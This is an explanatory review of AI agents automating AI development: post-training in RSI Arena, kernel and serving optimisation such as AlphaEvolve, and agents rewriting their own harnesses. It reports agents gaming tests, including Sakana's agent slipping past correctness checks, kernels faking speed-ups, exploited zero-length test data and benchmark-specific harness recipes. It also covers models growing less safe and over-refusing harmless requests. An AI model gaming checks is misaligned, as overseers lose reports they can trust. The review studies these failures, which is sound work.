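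An agent setting up reinforcement learning has to supply the tasks, a program that grades the answers, and a training loop in which the model keeps producing new attempts. According to *RSI-Prime* (2026), the Agent² RL-Bench benchmark tests whether agents can build and run such a pipeline, including one in which the model interacts with a live environment. Agents that are free to choose their method mostly avoid reinforcement learning. Every agent in Rank and colleagues' March study relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. They always ran it after fine-tuning, with a simple reward for a correct final answer.

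This caution may be sensible when an agent has ten hours and one chip. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, and a model that solves 2% of competition problems rarely earns a reward to learn from. In the puzzle task of AI4AI-Bench, agents got a perfect score by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation. Still, very little public evidence shows that agents can design good rewards for tasks that a program can't easily mark.

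### Training a general assistant

A company that releases an assistant doesn't know what its users will ask. In the autumn of 2026, agents in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a similarly open job. They had to train the strongest model possible, with no benchmark named in the instructions, but they were told that people would judge the results as well. Ten agents, each running a different frontier model, started from the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model. Each had six days, 1,000 chip-hours on a shared cluster and $300 for its own model calls.

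Huang and colleagues then ran 20 benchmarks, 16 of capability and 4 of safety. They measured progress on benchmark b against Nvidia's own post-trained version of the same model:

progress(b) = 100 × ( agent(b) − base(b) ) / ( Nvidia(b) − base(b) )

On each benchmark, a model scores 0 if it is no better than the base and 100 if it equals Nvidia's version. Its overall score is the median across the 12 capability benchmarks on which Nvidia's version beats the base by more than 10 points.

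All ten agents produced working assistants. GPT-6 Astra's model closed a median of 76% of the gap, and the others closed between 32% and 57%. The agents used similar recipes. Every agent began with supervised fine-tuning on public data, and six went on to preference optimization. Four had models generate extra examples and checked them automatically. For example, GLM-5.3 had a model attempt 14,949 mathematics problems and discarded the wrong answers. Two agents found benchmark questions in their training data and removed them unprompted.

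The agents spent much of their effort getting the training to run. Nvidia had never trained the base model's end-of-answer marker, so every agent had to teach its model to stop. Grok 4.7 spotted the problem within five minutes. GLM-5.3 ran 39 test jobs over seven hours with a standard training program, then wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. People still operated the cluster, and the researchers set a limit when the agents' jobs reserved so much memory that other jobs could not start.

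The agents left about 3,000 of their 10,000 chip-hours unused, and those that used more did not get better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 chip-hours, when its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the model had closed only 41% of the gap, yet people rated it above two models whose agents had used about 1,000 chip-hours each. Astra chose its final checkpoint at hour 43 of 144 and found nothing better in the remaining four days. More computing is of little use to an agent whose tests can't distinguish better models from worse ones, and some agents chose between checkpoints on as few as eight prompts.

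### What people preferred

For the human ratings, visitors to a language-model conference and people online put their own questions to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. Voters like length. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by fitting the votes to a formula with a separate term for style:

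P(A beats B) = σ( ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ · z )

Here r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings, z is the difference between their answers in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, and γ is how much voters care about each difference. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The fit estimates the ratings and γ together, so a rating describes how a model would do if both answers had the same length and format. The published scale gives the average model 1,000 points, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes.

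With this adjustment, Astra's model and Nvidia's were about level, at 1,095 and 1,094. Without it, Nvidia's led by 1,182 to 1,161, which amounts to winning about 53% of the votes between them. Neither figure is simply correct, because the adjustment removes both the advantage longer answers get from readers who reward padding and the advantage they get when they contain more of what the user needs. Nvidia's model also ran with its reasoning mode off, so the comparison doesn't show the best that Nvidia's post-training can do.

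Voters' ratings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.73 with the models' progress on the benchmarks, but almost none with their scores in competition mathematics. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long reasoning, and that model scored 66.7 on AIME, compared with 21.7 for Nvidia's. Voters still ranked Muse Spark's model eighth of ten, partly because it often reached its length limit before giving an answer.

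### Learning from users' votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, including the questions, both answers and the vote. It then had three more days and 500 chip-hours to improve the model. The second round of voting included Nvidia's unchanged model as a common reference.

Eight of the ten models came closer to Nvidia's in the style-adjusted ratings. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, enough to raise a model's win rate in an even contest from 50% to 54%. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, going from 207 points behind Nvidia's to 35 behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever", but another model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before, so longer answers don't explain all of the improvement.

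The gain is weaker evidence for the value of votes than it looks, because the agents also had more time and computing, and no comparison group continued without the votes. All ten gaps also depend on the rating of Nvidia's model, which joined the four-day first round of voting only on the third day. An error in that rating would move every result in the same direction. The median change on the benchmarks was just 2 points of the gap, and models that gained with voters were no more likely than the others to gain on the benchmarks. Astra's model did improve, from 76% of the gap to 87%, but its answers became shorter, and in a set of 65 direct contests with Nvidia's model after the second round, it won 18 and lost 39.

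The instructions never mentioned safety, and the trained models varied widely on it. The base model scored 16.9 on StrongREJECT, a test on which a higher score means that the model's answers to harmful requests are more useful. After the first stage, the models that Gemini, Grok and Muse had trained scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, while the other seven scored 12.2 or less. The three highest-scoring models refused between 54% and 64% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for Nvidia's. The base model refused a similar share, 61%, but when it did answer, it was rarely coherent enough to be useful. Training therefore made these three models more dangerous mainly by making them more capable without teaching them to refuse.

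The second stage made MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model less safe, raising its score from 2.6 to 24.5 even as its rating with voters improved, but it made three other models safer. Refusing more requests does not fully solve the problem. One first-stage model had the lowest risk score on another benchmark but refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for Nvidia's model. An agent that optimises for votes or capability scores has no reason to balance safety against needless refusals unless someone includes that balance in its goal.

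### Why narrow targets fall first, and what remains

The share of the gap closed now looks similar for the two kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% on single tests and Astra closed 76% on a general assistant, though Astra is newer and had 100 times as much computing power for its one model as Sol had for each of its 28. On single tests, agents clearly beat the official models in function calling. In the first stage of RSI Arena, only 10 of the 120 scores behind the progress figures were higher than Nvidia's.

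Narrow targets are easier for two reasons. An agent that knows the test can measure every attempt against it, whereas the agents in RSI Arena had to guess what would count and write their own tests. The agent can also let the model's other abilities get worse. Google's version of Gemma had to chat, write code and handle many languages, while the agent's version only had to call functions. The Muse model, a general assistant that an agent trained this way, excelled at one kind of mathematics but disappointed the people who used it.

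Post-training at a frontier company is a much larger job than either. The Olmo team's extended reinforcement learning run alone used about 113,000 chip-hours, more than a hundred times what each agent had in the first stage of RSI Arena. Olmo 3 is a small project by the standards of the leading companies, and Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming infeasible for everyone else. Much of the computing in frontier post-training goes to reinforcement learning, and none of the ten recipes that Huang and colleagues report for the first stage included it.

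The agents also worked from published recipes and public datasets, often with help from a stronger model. A company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to copy from, and published recipes won't put it ahead. Meng, Du and colleagues ran one small experiment that comes closer to this situation. An agent running Kimi K2.6 had 20 hours and a budget of $2,000 to make the already post-trained Kimi K2.6 better at fixing software bugs, again with Opus 4.8 available to write examples.

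The original model solved 33% of the 100 tasks. Training on the first dataset the agent tested lowered the score to 8%, because a conversion script had dropped the results of the model's tool calls. After the agent repaired the script and used longer examples, the score rose to 21%. To check whether training itself was doing the damage, the agent trained the model for a single step on one tiny example, which should have changed almost nothing. That version scored 22%, so part of the shortfall probably came from chance or a fault in the set-up, though none of the agent's real datasets scored any higher.

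## Inference: making the model cheaper and faster to run

Inference engineering aims to produce the same output on the same chips in less time. OpenAI and Google both report that agents now do part of this work on the systems that run their models.

### What happens when a model runs

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The serving software keeps the model's intermediate results for past tokens in the chip's memory, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows as the conversation gets longer. In long conversations, it can take up as much memory as the model's parameters, according to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT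 Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers.

During decode, a chip spends most of its time reading parameters and cached results from memory. Serving software therefore batches requests from many users, so one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. Larger batches raise throughput, the number of tokens each chip produces per second, and so lower the cost per token. But each pass takes longer, so every user's answer appears more slowly.

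Kernels are small programs that run on the chip and do the arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel also controls how the chip divides up the calculation and moves data between fast and slow memory. If it does either badly, much of the chip sits idle.

Kernel writing suits agents well because an agent can check a new kernel's speed and output within minutes. It can also test the kernel on the same chip and with the same matrix sizes that the company uses, whereas pre-training researchers have to hope that a gain on a small model will hold for a large one.

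### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented example is Google's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), an agent that improves programs by repeatedly editing and testing them. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then puts several earlier versions and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit. The system runs the edited program, usually on small tests before larger ones, and stores it with its score for use in later prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes better ones.

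One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini on TPUs, its own AI chips. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Google's engineers had written a rule that chose the tile size for any shape, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with, and kept the other half for testing. The team timed every candidate rule on real TPUs. The rule only changes how the kernel divides the work, so a bad rule could slow the kernel down but couldn't make its results incorrect.

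The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues put the equivalent human effort at several months, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), put it at weeks.

These two percentages show how much of the training time the kernel took up:

total time saved = kernel's share of total time × fraction of the kernel's time saved

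If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its share of training time was 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3%. If instead its speed rose by 23%, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, and its share was 5.3%. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had improved the "practical running time" by 23%, which fits the first reading better. The 1% reduction in training time is rounded, so the kernel's share could be from about 2% to 8%. On either reading, eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

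AlphaEvolve's other results show the same gap between local and overall gains. It made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step, 32% faster for a model that Google serves on GPUs. The compiler that generated that code had already optimized it heavily, and human experts confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which is a much smaller percentage than 32% but applies to every machine Google has.

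The kernel result is a rare case where an agent's improvement clearly helped train later models, because Google used the faster kernel to train later versions of Gemini. People still chose the target and wrote the scoring function. The speedup was also small and would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each turn of the feedback loop takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company now regularly uses the system to design its next TPUs. The system had also found better rules for deciding what to drop from a cache, in two days instead of months.

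### When a faster kernel is not faster

Many published speed-ups have turned out to be wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. It soon withdrew the claim. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* records that the agent had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the company apologised. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar trick, in which a kernel that does nothing passes because the test reads its output from reused memory. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), Sakana's researchers later built a stricter test and used it to show that kernels could pass the original checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

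A weak baseline can mislead even when nobody cheats. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the popular KernelBench test, which has about 250 problems. The original test timed PyTorch without TF32, a common setting that runs matrix multiplications at slightly lower precision on faster parts of the chip. A model could "beat" PyTorch just by switching TF32 on. *KernelBench-Verified* turned it on for PyTorch and added hidden inputs, including negative numbers. On H200 chips, the average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which means its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. One of its kernels was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. Because the original test contained no negative numbers, that kernel had scored a speed-up of 374 times.

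The 0.88 understates what agents can do. The models had five tries at each kernel but couldn't run their code, whereas an agent can test and revise. The average also includes kernels that ran slower than PyTorch, and an engineer would not use those. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the problems. In the original *KernelBench* (2025), models had one try per problem and beat the weaker baseline on fewer than 20%.

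Incorrect outputs are harder to catch than a bad baseline. *Omokage* (2026) tested agents on kernels for scientific computing. Of 67 solutions that passed its tests, 28 failed closer inspection, half for wrong outputs and half for engineering errors. In an earlier round, the agents had to write code to find the shortest routes through a network. The random test data contained so many links of length zero that every shortest route also had length zero. Four models exploited this, and their solutions ran 24 to 78 times faster than the calculated limit for a genuine solution. Checking for speed-ups beyond what the hardware allows would catch such cases, but it would miss a wrong kernel with a believable speed-up.

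AlphaEvolve's kernel result avoided most of these problems. The baseline was the rule Google's experts had written and were using, the test included shapes AlphaEvolve had not seen, and the gain reduced total training time.

### Tuning the whole serving system

A faster kernel may barely speed up the whole service. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun et al., 2026) cites a case in which kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times faster on their own made the full system at most 1.25 times faster. The rest of the time goes to communication between chips and to CPU work, such as scheduling requests. Engineers also have to choose the batch size, how to split the model across chips, and how to manage the KV cache, and the best choice for each depends on the others.

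Lee and colleagues gave this whole job to agents running Claude Opus 5.5. The agents started from vLLM, a widely used open serving program, with its recommended settings for each of four open models on a server with eight H100s. They could change the settings and the code. After 24 hours, with 32 requests in progress at once, throughput was 12% to 52% higher, depending on the model, and each user's answer appeared 31% to 77% faster. Scores on two standard accuracy tests changed by at most 0.23 percentage points.

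The size of the gain depends heavily on how busy the server is, as the results for one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, show:

| Requests at once | Software | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Default | 81.9 | 151 |
| 32 | Tuned by agents | 124.8 | about 197 |
| 64 | Default | 28.8 | 42 |
| 64 | Tuned by agents | 144.1 | about 197 |

At 64 requests the tuned system has five times the output of the default one, mostly because the default system slows down badly under that load. A competent engineer would not have run it that way, so the 52% gain at 32 requests is a fairer figure, though it is still measured against default settings rather than an expert's best work. Lee and colleagues mention that software changes alone once raised the throughput of another model, DeepSeek-R1, by a factor of 14 on the same hardware, so untuned software can leave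 a lot of room for improvement.

Testing is much slower here than for a single kernel. Each change required restarting the system and measuring it at five levels of load, which took 1.3 hours. In a 24-hour run with ordinary testing, benchmarks occupied the server for 18.8 hours. The agents' work slots were idle 89% of the time, and adding agents would only have lengthened the queue for the server. Of the 17 changes that reached testing, 11 failed or brought no worthwhile gain.

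Lee and colleagues therefore built a simulator that estimates the effect of a change in about four minutes on an ordinary processor. Whenever an agent rewrites a kernel, the agent measures the new version and updates the simulator. Accepted changes are checked in batches on the real server. With the simulator, the agents matched the slower method's best 24-hour result 3.9 times sooner on average. However, the simulator does not model the work done on the server's ordinary processor. In one run, 42% of the total gain came from four changes that the simulator could not judge, most of which reduced that work. The agents found them only because they still tested on the real server occasionally.

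OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels, and that this and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%. The model also analysed live traffic, tested new ways to spread requests across machines, and searched for the best settings for each kind of workload. A fall in total cost is better evidence than a kernel benchmark because it also accounts for the parts of serving that kernels don't affect. But OpenAI did not name the hardware or say how much its engineers contributed. Those engineers told ByteByteGo that a change that looks good in offline tests can still do harm in real traffic.

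### Guessing ahead and using smaller numbers

Speculative decoding gets around the slow, one-token-at-a-time nature of decode. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake, then adds one token of its own. If each guess is right with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

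1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

If a small draft model guesses four tokens and each guess is right 80% of the time, one pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average instead of one. Raising the accuracy to 85% yields 3.71, or 10% more. Because the large model checks the guesses, a better draft model saves time without changing the quality of the answers.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol improve its own draft model. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It then launched and monitored the training run, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI says the changes raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15% over its previous system. Sol carried out a complete cycle of research and training on a small model, and the result directly speeds up Sol itself.

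Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data the chip reads during decode to about a quarter, but rounding the numbers can make the answers worse. The closest well-documented result for agents is on writing the kernels that quantized models need. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 kernel problems for Nvidia's B200 chip, taken from 124 AI models, and 33 of the problems use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a fixed baseline and 1.0 if it reaches the theoretical limit of the hardware. An agent's kernels had a median score of 0.732 across all 235 problems.

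Lin and colleagues at Nvidia also flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for gaming the test. Quantization is harder to automate than it looks because a lower-precision kernel gives slightly different numbers by design, so you can't tell whether the change is acceptable by comparing its output with the original's. Someone has to run the whole model on enough tasks to detect a loss of quality.

### Spending computation on reasoning

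A company can also use more computing power for inference to get better answers, for example by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. AlphaEvolve works this way. Its Gemini models did not change during a search, but thousands of proposals with feedback produced much better results than a single answer could. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method from 1969.

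Results depend on how the system uses computation as well as how much it uses. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that kept showing the model the same starting program instead of its best earlier attempts. With an equal computing budget, that version did worse on both problems they tried. AlphaEvolve also lets the model write and refine some of its own instructions, and the matrix results got worse when they removed this feature. This is a small example of a model improving how it uses its own inference, though people designed the search around it.

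Another option is to train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose between rewriting the harness of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and updating its weights with reinforcement learning. Combining the two produced a kernel for predicting protein structures that took 1,017 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,161 for the previous best. The test used only one input size, so the kernel may do less well on others.

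### How cheaper inference feeds back

Better inference lets the same chips run more agents. It can also make each agent generate text faster, which helps with serial work, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

Suppose agents on a fixed set of chips complete 1,000 research projects a month. Each project has ten rounds, and in each round an agent spends two hours generating text and four hours waiting for an experiment. With the gains that Lee and colleagues measured at 32 requests, throughput would rise from 81.9 to 124.8 tokens per second, so the chips could generate enough text for about 1,520 projects a month. The speed for each user would rise from 151 to 197, cutting the generation time in each round to 1 hour 32 minutes and the length of a project from 60 hours to about 55.

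The company could therefore run 52% more projects, but each would finish only 8% sooner. Even if generation took no time, each project would still need 40 hours of experiments. The 520 extra projects would also need chips for their experiments, and if the company had none to spare, the extra agents would have to wait.

These improvements don't make the model more capable by themselves. A correct kernel or a better draft model gives essentially the same answers, right or wrong, in less time. The savings can pay for more attempts, but that helps only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise the success. For example, if a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts and a reliable checker is available, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Running 52% more attempts for the same money raises that chance to 78%.

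The results have to go back into training for the gain to last. Cheaper inference lets developers generate more worked examples and more attempts for reinforcement learning, which post-training can use to produce a better model. Novikov and colleagues described a natural next step for AlphaEvolve as training the next base model on what the current one found through search, so that the new model needs less search to do as well.

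## The harness: agents rewriting the software around the model

AlphaEvolve got better results from unchanged Gemini models because of its harness, the software around them. A coding agent's harness typically includes prompts, tools, a control loop, permission checks and rules for what to keep in the model's limited context. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and identifies seven subsystems that all of them have in some form.

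The choice of harness can matter about as much as the choice of model. On Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding test that fixes the prompt, budget and scoring, changing the harness shifts scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifts them by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026). On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7 in another, barely more than the base models score with no training. The size of such gaps depends on how bad the worst harness in the comparison is, so they are better evidence of how much a poor harness lowers scores than of how much a good one could still raise them.

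The harness is also the easiest of the four parts for an agent to change. An agent that can fix other people's software can also edit its own, which is the idea behind *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). An edit needs no training, and restoring the old file undoes a bad edit.

### How the search works

Most systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Run the current harness on a set of tasks and record every step.
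2. Have a language model read the failures and look for causes that recur.
3. Have it propose one or more edits to the harness.
4. Run each edited version on the tasks.
5. Keep an edit if the score improves, and discard it otherwise.
6. Store the versions with their results, and repeat.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, write the selection step as

H(t+1) = whichever of H(t) and its edited versions has the highest Ŝ(H; D)

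H(t) is the harness in round t, D is the set of tasks used for the search, and Ŝ is the average score on those tasks, measured from a limited number of attempts.

Because D stays the same, a version can win by luck without being a better harness. Suppose an agent passes each of 64 tasks half the time, and ten edits have no effect. Each version's score will typically be off by about 6 points, and the best of the ten will score about 60% on average, although its true rate is 50%. A version can also win because it contains knowledge about those particular tasks, which is useless elsewhere.

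### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to AIDE²

Besides its gains on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) improved from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding test. It picks the next version to modify at random from its archive, favouring versions with high scores and few successors. The design has two weak points. First, a fixed procedure, which people wrote for coding tasks, turns the test results into instructions for what the agent should improve. Second, the design relies on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at editing its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test score and its potential for further self-improvement.

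*Hyperagents* makes the fixed procedure editable by putting the agent that does the task and the editor that improves it in one program. Scores on the Polyglot coding benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, but the editable procedure made little difference to that result. It helped in other fields, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. Over 100 rounds, the system reached 71% accuracy on new papers, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewing agent. In a control run that kept the original editor, the median score stayed at zero.

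That zero is misleading, because the starting agent failed only by giving answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss would get about 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after the researchers adapted its instructions to the new tasks by hand, which was not statistically significantly different from 71%. The editable editor saved people some engineering but did not clearly outperform their manual changes.

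To test the editors separately, the researchers took programs that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot training, froze their editors, and gave each 50 rounds to build a grader for olympiad mathematics solutions. The original editor typically achieved nothing, while the evolved editors produced large gains, almost none of which came from the task code they brought with them. The evolved editors had learned to keep notes between rounds and to track performance. This is good evidence that an editor got better at making improvements. But the starting grader scored zero because of its output format, so part of the advantage may come from knowing how to fix that. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing versions stayed fixed in the main experiments.

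In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each of three models improve its own harness without help from a stronger model. Each harness started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. The system grouped failures by cause, and the model proposed several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The researchers split the tasks into two sets and showed the model failures from only one. The system kept an edit if it raised the number of passes in at least one set and lowered it in neither.

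Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. GLM-5 had both the smallest gain, 3.5 points on SWE-bench, and the largest, 40.6 points on AppWorld (from 44.4% to 85.0%). AppWorld tests work across several applications. Many of the edits are a sentence or two of advice. MiniMax M2.5's new harness included an instruction to create the required output file early, and a warning after 50 tool messages that the model might be stuck. Qwen3.5's included an instruction never to repeat a failed command unchanged.

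Scores on the second group of tasks are not a clean test because they helped determine which edits were kept, even though the paper calls the group held-out. The group was also small. On Terminal-Bench, the percentages correspond to 21 tasks attempted twice, so MiniMax's increase from 40.5% to 61.9% is nine more successes in 42 attempts.

Weco AI made a bolder claim in July 2026 for AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes an inner agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, that writes and tests code for machine-learning and algorithm-design problems, and an outer agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, that edits the inner agent's search method, prompts and safeguards. In 100 rounds over eight days, about 90% of the proposed changes failed to beat the best version so far, and the rest produced seven successively better agents.

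The two best agents outperformed a harness that Weco's engineers had tuned for two years. They did so on three benchmarks that the search had not used, covering machine-learning engineering, programming contests and weather forecasting. The outer agent had devised a new way to divide effort among competing solutions. It had also cut the prompts to a sixteenth of their length, which left money for more attempts. Weco gave every version the same dollar budget, so no harness could win by spending more. The system selected the inner agents using hidden scores, separate from the ones they were shown.

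Comparing eight days with two years makes the achievement look larger than it is. The search started from a version of Weco's own agent, and it worked only on problems where a program could score each attempt. The evolved code is also complex, contains unused parts and is harder for people to maintain. The improved agent was not clearly better at improving agents, either. When Weco put one of the new versions in charge of the outer loop, progress levelled off after about 20 rounds instead of 40, but the final results were not significantly better.

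Agents can also build a harness from a very small starting program. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each expanded a 49-line program into a harness that performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also performed about as well as they did on benchmarks that weren't used to develop it. Some of the tests had few tasks, so they could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

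### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Daniel Vaughan's *HarnessDev* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name in which six models build a harness from a skeleton that scores zero, then revise it over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 built the best one, which scored 67.8 overall, compared with 86.2 for human-engineered harnesses. It slightly beat the human reference in writing and clearly beat it in data analysis, but solved only 52% of the web-research problems, compared with 92% for the reference.

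The revision stage is the better test of whether gains last. The table shows the change in points for the four models with full results. In the last column, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the harness that the other model had revised.

| Model that revised its harness | Practice tasks | New tasks, same model | New tasks, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
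| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

On new tasks, Qwen and DeepSeek lost most of their gains, while Opus kept its gains. The models also chose poorly among their versions. Only two of the nine versions they declared final matched their best performance on new tasks.

Xia and colleagues tested how well the gains from evolving a harness carry over to different kinds of work. They used each of five methods to evolve a harness for Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of legal tasks, then ran the resulting harnesses unchanged on new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The table shows the change in score from the starting harness, in points.

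| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Other professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

All five methods helped on new legal tasks, so none had merely memorised the old ones. But what four of them learned helped little or not at all with other work.

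RRSI, the team's own method, makes overfitting harder. It allows fewer edits per round as the search goes on, which makes it easier to see which edit helped. A language model reads each edit before testing and rejects any that mention particular tasks, names or answers. A new version must score no worse than the best so far, allowing for normal variation between runs, and if it uses more tokens, it must score higher. The system also marks components for removal when they stop helping.

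Without these rules, the same search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks but only 0.6 on other work. The harness it produced used 3.8 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.4 million for RRSI's and 1.6 million for the original. RRSI's harness still uses about 55% more tokens than the original, and part of its gain comes from that extra computation.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found no average gain when it used separate Terminal-Bench tasks for the search and the final test. The evolved harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

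New tasks don't always expose overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines ALFWorld, a test in which an agent directs a simulated household robot through text. Evolved harnesses did almost perfectly on new tasks, even though the researchers had kept several types of task out of the search. But on average, 89% of the gain came from overfitting. Some harnesses contained fixed recipes that exploited how the benchmark builds its tasks, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model. The model that wrote the harnesses may have been trained on material about the benchmark.

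Overfitting can be partly fixed. *Harmony Harness* (2026) stores general lessons separately from those specific to a benchmark, and loads only the general ones outside that benchmark. When the researchers moved its harnesses between two tests of writing secure code, scores rose by 14.2 points in one direction and 23.3 in the other, while Meta-Harness lowered scores in both directions.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used games in *SelfImprove-Bench* to measure how far gains spread, because they could generate new levels and control the difficulty. They tested three methods, including Hyperagents, on six games. Of the 18 combinations of method and game, 16 improved on new levels of the same difficulty, 14 on harder levels, and 9 on a different game that demands the same main skill. In 8 of the 18, the agent did worse than before on levels it had already played, so refinement can undo earlier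 progress. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, and some changes are tiny, so the overall decline from 16 to 9 is more reliable than any single result.

### Do they carry over to other models?

A harness that helps one model can hurt another. In the HarnessDev results above, GPT-5.5's revisions helped GPT-5.5 on new tasks but lowered Gemini's score by ten points. Daniel Vaughan also reports that the score for the code harness Opus built fell from 69.3% to 33.0% when Gemini ran it. That comparison is less informative, because Gemini might do worse than Opus in any harness.

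*Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested whether a harness built for one model helps other models repair security flaws. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked, though a harness built for Gemma raised it more, by 32.2 points. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex helped all six other models, by about 10 points on average. But the evaluation split had only 18 tasks, so the 8-point gain for GPT-5.3-Codex itself amounts to one or two tasks.

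Procedures that many models lack will transfer better than corrections for one model's habits. A developer who wants the full benefit still has to repeat the search for each new model, because some of the gain does not carry over. Repeating it is practical, since *Reinforcement Building* needs only a few hundred practice runs per model.

### Does a stronger model make the gains redundant?

Many of the edits described here, such as a reminder not to repeat a failed command, correct mistakes that a better model would not make. The size of the gains fits this view. The RRSI search raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench by 14.1 points, from 64.6 to 78.7, but the stronger Opus 4.8's by only 6.0, from 74.2 to 80.2. In HarnessDev, Opus gained the least on the practice tasks.

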